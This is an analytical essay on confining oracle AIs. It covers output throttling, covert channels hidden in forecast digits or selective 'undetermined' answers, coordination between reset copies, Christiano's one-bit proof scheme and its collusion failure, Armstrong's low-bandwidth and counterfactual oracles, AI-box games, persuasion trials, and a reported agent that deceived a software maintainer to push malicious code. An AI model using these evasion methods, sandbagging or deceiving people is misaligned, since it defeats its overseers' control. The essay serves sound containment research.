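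Outsiders also couldn't tell how OpenAI had chosen the questions. It published the results it judged significant enough and didn't release the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae reported that OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model worked in a way that is reasonable for research but that a rule about permitted questions has to prevent. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to also publish the problems the model had failed to solve. If an AI were suspect, its keepers could check such a list for deliberate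 failures.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of another famous problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory used in physics. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. They wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. At 2,750 bits a page, the proof carries about 3.2 million bits. If an untrusted AI had written it, the physicists would have to expose themselves to all of those bits before they could say whether the theorem was true. With a formal proof and a reliable checker, they could find out without reading any of the proof, provided they had written the statement of the theorem themselves.

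## Yes-or-no answers and other very short outputs

Keepers who only want to know whether a theorem is true need one bit from the AI, even if the proof is a thousand pages long. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered limiting an oracle to answers about that short on every subject. Under this restriction, called output throttling, the AI may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and independent experts search its answers for hidden messages. After each answer, the keepers reset the AI to its original state, an idea from the philosopher Toby Ord.

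An AI can do very little to persuade its keeper with a yes-or-no or similarly short answer. It can't describe the diseases it would cure, threaten anyone or explain away a mistake. A keeper who asks whether a compound is toxic and reads "no" will probably do whatever she had already planned to do in that case.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses limits on an AI's output as informational containment, which restricts the information that leaves the box, whereas physical containment stops the machine from acting on the world directly. According to the encyclopaedia article *AI capability control*, which draws on the book, a yes-or-no oracle could give its best guess in a single bit and might use a few extra bits to show its confidence.

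Those extra bits are useful because "yes, 51 per cent" and "yes, 99 per cent" call for different decisions. With two extra bits, the AI can attach one of four confidence levels to each yes or no, making eight possible answers. A probability to three decimal places, such as 0.374, is one of about 1,000 values and carries nearly 10 bits, more than six times the 1.58 bits in a choice among "yes", "no" and "undetermined".

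The last digit of a forecast is almost useless to the keepers, but the AI can use it as a code. Suppose the keepers penalise each forecast by its squared error, (*q* − *x*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An AI that believes the probability is *p* but states *q* raises its expected penalty by (*q* − *p*)². It can end its answer in any digit by moving at most 0.005 from what it believes, which adds at most 0.000025 to the expected penalty. It can therefore send 3.3 bits per answer with a loss of accuracy the keepers would never notice. If they round every probability to the nearest tenth before anyone reads it, they lose little useful information and stop the AI from using this code.

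### Forty short answers

The 2012 paper itself objects to throttling because people will break a complicated question into many simple ones. A laboratory that may not ask how a compound works can still ask forty yes-or-no questions about it. If each answer can be "yes", "no" or "undetermined", forty answers can form 3^40, or about 1.2 × 10^19, different transcripts, which is 63 bits. Forty probabilities to three decimal places carry about 400 bits. By the bound from random answers, each three-way answer can triple the chance of a disaster, so the bound no longer gives any guarantee against the one-in-a-trillion disaster once the 26th question is answered. If the keepers don't allow "undetermined", this happens at the 40th.

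Forty answers give the experts much more to search than a single answer does, but without knowing the code they can't tell a coded transcript from an honest one. A message that nobody can detect won't persuade a keeper, though. Only a reader who knows the code can understand it, and the most likely reader is a later copy of the same AI. The keepers should therefore keep old transcripts away from the AI. Even a question that begins "You told us last week that these six compounds were safe" gives it back some of the memory that the reset erased.

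An AI can also steer its keepers without a coded message. Just as it could deliberately fail at proofs in one field, it could answer "undetermined" to questions in any field it wanted people to leave alone. The experts would have no hidden message to find. Spot checks can expose a false yes or no, but they don't help much with a false "undetermined", because keepers who later learn that the true answer was yes still don't know whether the AI could have worked it out.

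The keepers could forbid "undetermined" and require a definite answer. Checking the AI's answers would then work again, but an honest AI would sometimes have to guess, and the keepers wouldn't know which answers were guesses. They could also ask for a confidence level to flag the guesses, but that would mean accepting more bits of output.

### Spelling out a plan in yeses and noes

An informal proof sketch, written in response to the 2012 paper, is meant to show that even a yes-or-no oracle is dangerous. It starts from a superintelligent oracle that has its own goal and answers truthfully until people trust it. At some point the oracle works out the best procedure for reaching that goal. A procedure that eventually finishes is an algorithm, which a computer can store as a finite string of zeros and ones. Anyone can recover the string by asking "Is the first bit 1?", "Is the second bit 1?",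 and so on. The conclusion is that the oracle can place the procedure somewhere in its long series of answers and lead people to carry it out.

A series of *n* yes-or-no answers can carry any string of *n* bits, but that doesn't mean anyone will read the string as a plan and follow it. The keepers choose the questions. If they ask whether each of forty compounds is toxic, the answers form a 40-bit string, but nobody runs that string as a program.

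One reader of the sketch raised roughly this objection, asking why anyone would request a string bit by bit. Another replied that someone with bad intentions might ask for a program to take over the world and collect it that way. The reply is fair, but it concerns a malicious user rather than a manipulative AI. A program of 1,000 lines, with 40 characters per line and eight bits per character, would take 320,000 questions, or about 222 days at one question a minute around the clock. The yes-or-no format would slow such a user considerably, but stopping him would require someone to refuse the questions.

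In a more modest and more plausible plan, the AI might give false answers to some ordinary questions so that the answers together have an effect no single one could. The reset should stop such long-term plans, but *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, which examines Ord's proposal, finds that the AI may be able to get around the restriction in principle. Whether it could do so in practice is unclear and depends on how well it can conceal its dishonest answers.

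If the AI uses forty yes-or-no answers to send a message unrelated to the questions, about half of the answers will be false. Keepers who check five of the forty at random then have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one false answer. To avoid detection, the AI has to lie only on questions that nobody can check soon, so if most questions are easy to check, it must spread the message over a much longer series.

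Each copy of the AI also has to know its place in the series. The copies can't communicate, but they are identical, so each can work out what the others would do. If a question includes a date or refers to an earlier answer, a copy can tell roughly which part of the message to send. Keepers can make this harder by writing all the questions in advance and asking them in random order, but then they can't follow up on a surprising answer.

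### A proof reduced to one bit

In the LessWrong post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to get long, valuable answers through a one-bit channel. He imagined an AI that is hostile to humanity but cares even more about a reward that its keepers control. The AI submits a proof to an automatic checker, and the keepers see only whether the checker accepted it, never the proof itself. They always get that result exactly ten minutes after asking, so the AI can't signal through its timing.

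The AI can't obtain a false "yes", because the checker accepts only valid proofs. A "yes" doesn't tell the keepers why the theorem is true, but Christiano had a way to recover the proof. The keepers ask for a proof one bit long, then two bits long, and so on, using a new AI each time. Once the checker accepts a proof of some length, they ask for one of that length that begins with 0. If the answer is no, they ask for one that begins with 1. They continue one bit at a time until they have the whole proof.

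Suppose a theorem's shortest valid proofs are 0110, 1011 and 1100. (Real proofs are far longer.) If the AIs always submit a proof when they can, the keepers first get a "yes" when they ask for a proof of four bits. They then get "yes" for a proof that begins with 0, "no" for 00, "yes" for 01, "no" for 010, and "yes" for 011 and 0110. This gives them the first of the three proofs in numerical order, rather than one chosen by an AI.

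An AI can change the result, however, by withholding a proof. If one AI submits nothing when asked for a proof that begins with 0, the checker reports "no", and the keepers go on to 1 and eventually arrive at 1011. If another AI also withholds a proof that begins with 10, they arrive at 1100. Both proofs are valid, so the checker can't detect anything wrong, even though the AIs have chosen the text that people will read. A commenter called apophenia argued more generally that an AI can prove a "yes" but not a "no", and that false "no" answers would let it choose the bits it sends.

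*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* also describes a quicker method, because asking two questions per bit would be impractical for long proofs. The keepers first find the proof's length by halving the range of possible lengths with each question, which takes about 40 questions for lengths up to a trillion bits. They then add random conditions, each met by about half of all possible proofs, and use another 40 questions to find how many conditions leave only one proof. They can then let the AI send the entire proof. Although the message is huge, the AI has no choice about what to send if only one text can pass the checker.

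The shortcut of asking fewer questions depends even more on the AIs' cooperation. By withholding proofs during the second set of questions, they can make the keepers settle on too few conditions. A vast number of proofs might then still qualify, and the last AI could send more information through its choice among them.

Christiano relied on incentives to prevent this. The keepers would punish any AI that failed to produce a proof, even if it honestly couldn't find one, and an AI that put its own reward first would never accept the punishment to help a later AI. Yudkowsky objected that AIs in similar situations could predict one another and coordinate without contact. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, suggested that they might coordinate on the first proof, in order, that contained a harmful message. Christiano answered that no AI would gain anything from the others to make up for its punishment.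 Vladimir Nesov thought that AIs that valued control of the outside world would coordinate to get it anyway.

The dispute was about the AIs' goals. A commenter, jimrandomh, defended Christiano's logic but doubted that the assumed goals would hold, because an AI that took over the world might be able to undo its punishment. About two years later, Wei Dai asked Christiano whether he still believed his argument, and he replied, "This scheme doesn't work." His concession applies to assembling a long answer out of many single bits when the AIs may be working together. The keepers can still learn from one bit that a proof exists.

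Christiano's preceding post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, deals with the different problem of ensuring that only the permitted bit leaves the box. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run an encrypted program without being able to read it. The program's output is also encrypted. If the keepers run the AI this way and store the secret key elsewhere, anyone who observes the computer should be unable to tell the AI from a harmless program. An AI that could send Morse code with the cooling fan could be told apart from a harmless program, so it would have broken the encryption. The keepers use the key to decrypt one bit, which records whether the AI's output passed an automatic test.

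Encrypting the AI's computation would close covert channels that Lampson thought nobody could list with confidence. But the cryptographer Craig Gentry had only recently shown that such encryption was possible, and Christiano called the known methods very inefficient. They also rest on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and a computer that handles the secret key may leak part of it as radiation. Encryption also can't protect the keepers from the answer they decrypt. Christiano acknowledged that if a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence the keepers who read its answer by choosing which solution to give.

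### A list of answers and the shortest harmful message

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) makes the idea of a very short output more precise. It assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and some argument exists that would convince its keeper, Alice, to let it out. Nobody knows how to model such an argument, so Armstrong replaces it with a secret key, *K*, and adds an eavesdropper, Eve, who sees everything Alice sees. The oracle gets the highest possible reward if Eve learns the key. Eve represents the person Alice would become after hearing the argument.

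Alice doesn't know how long the key is, so she estimates its length. She then gives the oracle a list, *L*, of permitted answers, with far fewer answers than there are possible keys. In symbols, |*L*| ≪ 2^|*K*|, where |*L*| is the number of answers on the list and |*K*| is the length of the key in bits. An oracle restricted in this way is a low-bandwidth oracle. A list is better than a limit on length alone because most short strings are gibberish and wouldn't help Alice.

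The oracle gives one answer per episode, which ends when Alice rewards it, and it cares only about its reward within that episode. Since it can't get the key to Eve with one item from the list, it can earn more only by choosing the item that Alice will reward most. So it has no reason to do anything except answer well. This holds for an oracle of any intelligence, provided that the box has no covert channels, the oracle really has these goals, and Alice hasn't overestimated the length of the key.

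"Much shorter" is an important part of the condition. A six-bit key has 64 possible values. If there were ten permitted answers, each pointing to a different key, and Eve were willing to try the key she was pointed to, the right key would be among the ten about 16 per cent of the time. Armstrong rules this out by assuming that Eve must be almost certain of the key before it does her any good. That assumption is less natural for the person she represents, since people do act on arguments that have only half convinced them. It becomes unnecessary when the possible keys far outnumber the permitted answers. With 1,000 answers and a 40-bit key, the corresponding chance is about one in a billion.

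Estimating the key's length is the hard part. Armstrong observed that the shortest harmful message could be tiny if the box is badly built and an answer can hack it, or enormous if the oracle has to convince a large group of sceptical outsiders who each have a veto. Keepers can therefore lengthen the key by changing who has the power to open the box, but measuring it is harder. If a volunteer playing the AI gets a keeper to break the rules with a 60-character message, the keepers learn that the key is at most about 60 bits long, at one bit per character of English. They need to know its minimum length, which a hundred failed attempts by volunteers can't establish for a superintelligence.

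If the list is short enough, the keepers may not need the estimate, because they can read every permitted answer in advance and decide what they would do after each. Christiano had the same idea about his single bit. The AI has much less chance of surprising people who have already considered everything it can say. Reading every answer is easy for eight compounds and tedious but possible for a thousand research projects. The method works only if the keepers stick to what they decided.

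### Choosing stocks and research projects

Armstrong's first example is a list of companies. Alice wants to know which company's shares will do best over the coming year. She rewards the oracle at the end of the year according to the rank, *r*, of the company it named:

*R* = (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1)

With 1,000 companies, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best, 0.999 for the second best and 0 for the worst, so it has little reason to distinguish between the top two. If Alice cares mostly about finding the best company, she can set the reward to 1/*r* instead, where *r* is the company's rank, so that the second best earns only half as much as the best. She may not need to explain her scoring rule, because a sufficiently capable oracle could predict how she will judge the results. She could therefore use it for goals that she can recognise but can't define.

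In another example, Alice has a thousand possible research projects in machine learning, biotechnology or economics, and wants to know which is most likely to succeed. She can't afford to fund them all to see whether the oracle was right. Armstrong suggests that she fund the project it names and one other, picked at random, and reward the oracle if its choice does better. This gives the oracle the same incentive as ranking the whole list would, because the project ranked *r* beats a randomly chosen rival with probability (1,000 − *r*)/999, which is the formula above with |*L*| = 1,000. Alice can therefore pay for two projects instead of a thousand, although half her money goes to the randomly chosen one.

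An AI can pick one of a thousand projects in about ten bits, and that choice could be worth a great deal. This is probably the best case for very short outputs, because people have already described the projects and need the AI only to pick one.

Even when an AI can only pick from a short list, its answer can change the outcome it predicts, as a published forecast of a bank run can. Armstrong built a small version of this problem, in which a simple neural network saw 14 of 26 imaginary companies and had to name the most profitable. In one variant, some companies gained 10 units of profit when the network named them, and others lost 10.

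In one case, the two best companies on the list are B and C, with expected profits of 22 and 21 if the network names neither. But B is one of the companies that suffer from being named. If the network names B, B's expected profit falls to 12, so C wins and the answer is wrong. If it names C, C's expected profit rises to 31 and the answer is right. A network rewarded for accuracy should therefore learn to name C. Its answer, which takes fewer than four bits, then determines which company comes out on top.

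Armstrong's advice is to ask questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Whether a compound is toxic doesn't depend on what an oracle says about it. Whether a bank will fail next month might. (He also designed a counterfactual oracle, which has to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.)

### One question or a long series

The 2017 argument covers one answer in one episode. Splitting a question between two oracles can fail, as with the two five-bit halves of a ten-bit answer. To show when splitting is safe, Armstrong uses a puzzle in which one of a hundred doors hides a prize and the others hide traps. The dangerous key is six bits long, so Alice mustn't let a single oracle choose among all hundred doors. She asks one oracle for the first digit of the right door's number and another for the second.

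Each oracle has only ten possible answers, enough to send three bits of the key but not all six. But Alice can't check the first digit until she has the second and opens a door, so each oracle can send half the key and both get the highest reward.

The plan fails if Alice can check each answer separately. Suppose there are ten doors, with ten more behind each, and a sign behind the correct first door shows that she chose correctly. She asks the first oracle for a door, goes through it, sees the sign and gives the reward, which ends that oracle's episode. The oracle would have gained nothing by sending Eve half a key, because nobody could have used the key until the other half arrived, after the oracle had received its reward. The second oracle can't complete a key because Eve doesn't have the first half.

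The sign changes the first oracle's motive but not the bound from random answers, because Alice still receives the same number of bits in total. The oracle might still send its half if it cared about what happened after its own reward, as Christiano's critics expected his AIs to. A comment on *Oracle paper*, a forum post about these designs, raises a similar possibility for the counterfactual oracle. Some outputs might improve every later oracle's chances of release, for example because the first one freed could take power and free the others. An oracle might favour such outputs if it thought others had already done the same for it.

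Checking each answer before asking the next question also takes time. If each answer takes a month to verify, forty take more than three years. The question of which of two cancer cures to develop first takes three years to settle, so a laboratory that strictly followed Armstrong's rule could ask only about three such questions in a decade.

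## Evidence that an AI's answers can sway people

A laboratory that asks its AI only three questions a decade gives up most of what it wanted from the AI. Whether it must be that strict depends partly on whether an AI smarter than its keepers can predict their reactions to a message better than they can. As evidence, Chalmers could cite only a few games in 2010 in which a person pretended to be the AI. Researchers have since run large trials with real AI systems, but the AIs in those trials could write whole paragraphs, far more than a strict keeper would allow.

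### The AI-box games

In March 2002 Yudkowsky met Nathan Russell in a private chat channel. Yudkowsky played a confined AI, Russell played the gatekeeper who could release it, and they had to talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay Russell $10 if he kept the AI in, but Russell let it out. In July Yudkowsky repeated the experiment with David McFadzean, this time for $20. McFadzean had said he couldn't imagine anything that even an AI far smarter than a human could say to get out, but he also released it.

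After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down the rules. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI, and may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can resist in any way, including by being illogical or dropping out of character. Some rules help the AI player. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer has to accept the AI player's word that it works, because the AI player supplies the result of every test. The gatekeeper also has to decide alone, while real keepers could have the cure tested in a laboratory and consult a colleague.

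Yudkowsky described three more games in his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could persuade them to release the AI. He won the first game and lost the other two, which brought his total to three releases in five games. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He thought the later gatekeepers were mostly curious, and not sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them.

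Five games are too few to estimate with any precision how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even a random sample of five with three releases would be compatible with any true release rate from about 15 to 95 per cent, and this sample was not random, since the players chose themselves. The games are also weak evidence that higher stakes made the gatekeepers harder to persuade. Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes ones, but if the stakes made no difference and the three releases fell at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would end in release three times in ten.

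A single game could refute someone who says that no words could ever make him open the box, but only if he opens it because of something he read. It is hard to know whether he did. A gatekeeper might give in because he enjoys the story, or because he hopes that a release will make other people take the danger seriously, and neither motive would be much help to a real AI. The rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome, so that nobody can read the conversation and say "I wouldn't have fallen for that". This secrecy also prevents anyone else from ruling out such motives.

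Other people have played with mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* reports two wins by Tuxedage in 2013, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI against a player called SoundLogic. Tuxedage had already lost a game as the AI, and lost two more games that September. The game Tuxedage won as the AI had stricter rules about attention, which barred the gatekeeper from answering every message with a single letter or reading other websites. Tuxedage didn't publish the log, but one reader said he had seen it and that the players had followed the rules. According to Tuxedage, AI players had won very few of the "many many" games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* records a later win by an AI player.

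When asked in the comments whether letting the AI out still seemed right, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought it didn't, and described having gone through a phase of wanting to release the AI. This change of mind deserves more attention than the score, because a real AI would need such a phase to last only until the keeper opened the box.

All of these AI players could write freely. Someone who typed 40 words a minute for half of a two-hour game would send 2,400 words, or about 13,000 bits at Shannon's estimate of one bit per character. So the games provide some poor-quality evidence that an ordinary person with that much text can sometimes persuade another to release the AI. They can't show whether a cleverer player could do it with less text.

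### Trials with real AI systems

Much better evidence on persuasion came in 2026 from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues). Its four experiments compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They registered their plans before collecting the data.

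In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
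|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from their own experiment alone, while the other rows pool several experiments.)

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly after the coaching, by an amount that could easily be chance.

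In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

The most useful result for a keeper comes from an AI that the researchers had limited to slower, shorter messages. Its messages averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds to arrive, similar to those of the coached debaters, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The restricted AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 either way.

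At one bit per character, the unrestricted AI sent about 10,500 bits in an average conversation and the restricted one about 1,900. Cutting the output by more than 80 per cent removed only about 30 per cent of the persuasive effect, 4.2 points out of 13.9. This suggests that limiting an AI to brief answers may not be enough to make it harmless. However, the researchers changed the length and the speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show what would happen below 1,900 bits, though the persuasive effect presumably disappears at some point.

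Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. The restriction reduced that number from about 37 to about 12. Across the different groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted most of the variation in persuasiveness. Other things must matter too, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims. But if the explanation is broadly right, a channel that accepts only the name of a compound removes most of what made these systems persuasive, since the AI can make only the one claim the keepers asked for.

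Keepers may not be able to trust themselves to notice when an AI is lying. In the same data, false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones were. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Keepers who read a page of explanation would need a way to check it that doesn't depend on how honest it seems.

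These results are only weak evidence that an AI could persuade its keeper to release it. The participants had no particular reason to resist, and the most they could lose was £1, whereas a keeper has been warned about the AI and may have resolved never to release it. Knowing the subject narrowed the AI's lead over human persuaders only from 7.0 points to 5.4. Prior opposition offered little protection either. Of the participants who started out against the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Still, changing sides on a policy question in an online survey has no consequences, and nobody in the trial had to break a serious promise.

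The effects also faded. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The fading matters a good deal for elections, where people may vote long after the conversation. It is much less reassuring for confinement, because a keeper who releases the AI and later regrets it can't undo the release.

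People can learn to distrust an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that AI systems out-persuaded people who were paid for success, and it included cases where the persuader was trying to deceive. But participants complied less over repeated interactions once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. Keepers of a confined AI should get the same benefit if they can check its answers quickly, but not if checking takes years.

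### An agent and a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI system tried to persuade people who had not volunteered for an experiment. AISI was testing how well AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on their own, could break into simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that getting malicious code into a real open-source project would help it finish the task. It submitted the code, then used false identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

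A student had examined the code and warned the maintainer about it. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent, and its replies made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He settled the matter with a test that didn't depend on who argued better. With some help from another AI, he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious.

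AISI disclosed the episode on 4 August. It had run the test 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test. It said it had not previously seen "deception of this severity that was targeted at a real person" without prompting. It also cautioned that it was unclear when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world rather than in a fictional exercise.

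The agent failed, which counts slightly against the strong claim about persuasive power, but the case is more informative about motive. The agent used deception as a means to an ordinary assigned task, and it needed no wish to escape. This matters because Chalmers had argued only that a sufficiently intelligent AI would escape if it wanted to, and a sceptic could reply that nobody would build a machine with such a wish. However, the agent was not confined. It could create accounts, write as much as it liked and submit working code, all of which a text terminal behind a strict keeper would prevent.

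### Chess advice from a possible enemy

Chess offers a safe way to study the position of a confined AI's keepers, because programs already play far better than any human. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed training two kinds of chess oracle. One would be trained to help the player it advised win, and the other to make the player lose by giving advice that looked good but wasn't. The player would know the odds of getting each kind, but not which kind they had.

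The experimenters could allow the oracle to name one move, name several, or add reasons. A typical position has roughly 30 legal moves, so naming one takes about five bits. Comparing the three conditions would show whether explanations help the player more than they help a hostile adviser. Miller and colleagues mainly wanted to find the lowest probability of the oracle being friendly at which listening to it was worthwhile. A threshold of 40 per cent would be worse for confinement than one of 20 per cent, because players should then ignore more oracles.

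To test whether the advice influenced the player, the experimenters would have the player choose a move before hearing it. The player could then keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested. The experimenters would also have to watch for hopeless positions, where even a probable enemy's advice is worth trying because the player will lose anyway.

The 2020 paper was a proposal and reported no games. It included a puzzle about doors that shows how an oracle could do harm with two very short answers. A player must open two doors out of many, and the oracle suggests one before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. A hostile oracle has no reason to give away the great prize, so if the player finds it behind the first door, the oracle is friendly and its second suggestion is safe.

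Suppose that one door hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second, and that the trap does more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle will give up the great prize so that the player trusts its second suggestion. If both kinds of oracle would name the great prize first, finding it does not help the player tell them apart. If the prizes are worth £100 and £10 and the trap costs £1,000, following the second suggestion is worthwhile only if the player is more than 99 per cent sure that the oracle is friendly. Otherwise it is better to open a door at random.

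With 1,024 doors, each suggestion carries ten bits. The oracle doesn't argue, and the only psychology it uses is the expectation that success earns trust. So the puzzle gives keepers a reason to worry about narrow channels that doesn't depend on the oracle's eloquence. But the puzzle is game theory and doesn't show that any existing system would play this way.

*Deception Chess* describes a related game with human advisers. A weak player called Alex played against a chess program with help from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted him to lose. They talked for about two and a half hours. Alex won, but he was 70 per cent confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. This deceiver had planned to win his trust with good advice and betray him later, but the program played so badly that the chance never came. The deceiver also invented a worry to steer Alex away from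 what seemed the best move. A computer later found that the worry was justified, so the attempted sabotage may have kept Alex from losing.

Alex said he had concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to test the advisers. This is encouraging for keepers who can check the answers they get, because he did well without knowing whom to trust. But the advisers were only a few hundred rating points stronger than he was, a much smaller gap than the one between a person and a superintelligence. They could also write as much as they wanted. The organiser managed only two games, so the result is weak evidence. Miller and colleagues had already warned that developers who outwitted a chess oracle might become too confident about handling a more general one.

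### Numbers that change another model

Experiments on subliminal learning used outputs that look much more restricted than an argument. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one language model, the "teacher", to adopt a trait such as an obsession with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and used them to train a second model, the "student", which had started from the same trained base model as the teacher. Although the sequences contained no references to cats, the student sometimes acquired the obsession, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, and might reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

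These experiments bear on the proposal that independent experts should search an oracle's answers for hidden messages. An expert who searched the numbers for references to cats would have found none, although the numbers could still change the student. But the student was a model that shared a base model with the AI that generated the numbers, and training adjusted its internal weights to make it produce similar sequences. A human keeper has no base model in common with the AI and would only read the numbers. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that a list of numbers could change a person's preferences or persuade a keeper to release the AI.

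They do support a narrower precaution, which is to avoid training later versions on an untrusted AI's answers, even if the answers contain only numbers and the AI never intended to send a message. Keepers already had a reason to hide old transcripts from later copies of an oracle.

The amount of data is also larger than it looks. A three-digit number can take 1,000 values, so a sequence of ten carries up to about 100 bits. A training set of 1,000 such sequences would carry up to about 100,000 bits, more than the 20-page conversation at the laxest level of communication. The effect may not be general either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The paper mostly studied models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, though the effect had appeared reliably in several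 of OpenAI's models.

### From paragraphs to a few bits

The trials directly support the claim that free text from current AI systems can change what many people think and how much they give away, and can do so better than text from skilled humans. They don't test the low-bandwidth oracle, whose keepers read one item from a short list. The shortest messages in the trials with human readers averaged 55 words, or about 300 bits, and the AI sent about six of them in a conversation. AI-box players have discussed a harder game in which the gatekeeper may end the conversation immediately, so the AI player can count on only one sentence. The person who suggested this game hadn't played it, and even a 20-word sentence carries about 110 bits.

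One bit is enough to free an AI if its keepers have promised to obey its answer to "Should we release you?", but that takes no persuasion. None of these experiments tested whether a few bits could get keepers to release an AI they had decided to keep confined.

In a fairly cheap first test, volunteers could act as gatekeepers in the AI-box game with a real AI that could answer each question only by choosing one of eight fixed replies. The organisers could publish every transcript, since eight known replies leave few secrets to protect. If 300 gatekeepers played and none released the AI, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that the release rate was below 1 per cent for that system and similar gatekeepers. They would still not know the rate for a cleverer system, or for gatekeepers who had relied on the AI's answers for a year.

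## Designs that remove the AI's reason to use the channel against its keepers

One reply to the tradeoff argument is to limit questions and answers, which restricts what an AI can do to its readers. Another is to remove its motive, on the view that an AI harms its readers on purpose only if they can help it achieve a goal. If its answers can't serve any of its goals, its keepers could accept whole pages from it, instead of the single choice that a low-bandwidth oracle may make. Designers have tried to arrange this by controlling when the AI receives its reward and what the reward depends on.

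### Forecasts that sometimes nobody reads

Armstrong's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* proposed a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same design, which handles each question as follows:

1. The keepers ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months' time.
2. The oracle writes its answer.
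3. A random device erases the answer with some small probability, such as 1 per cent.
4. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the keepers switch it off. Only then do they read what it wrote.
5. If the device does erase the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

A threat or a clever argument is useless in an erased answer because nobody reads it. It may work in an answer that people do read, but the oracle gets no reward for it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I (2019)* observes that whenever such a system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability. The oracle must not be able to predict what the random device will do, because if it knew that people would read a particular answer, it would have no reason to make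 that answer accurate.

Suppose a regulator asks how likely a bank is to suffer a run next month. The oracle believes the chance is 10 per cent if it says nothing, and that publishing "10 per cent" wouldn't change this. Publishing "100 per cent" would make a run certain. The reward for a graded forecast is 1 minus its squared error.

| Forecast | Average reward if every forecast is published and graded | Average reward if 1% are erased and only those are graded |
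|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.91 | 0.0091 |
| 100 per cent | 1 | 0.001 |

An ordinary oracle gets more reward by announcing the run, because the announcement causes it, whereas the counterfactual oracle gets about nine times as much reward by giving its honest estimate. The regulator can still read 99 out of 100 forecasts.

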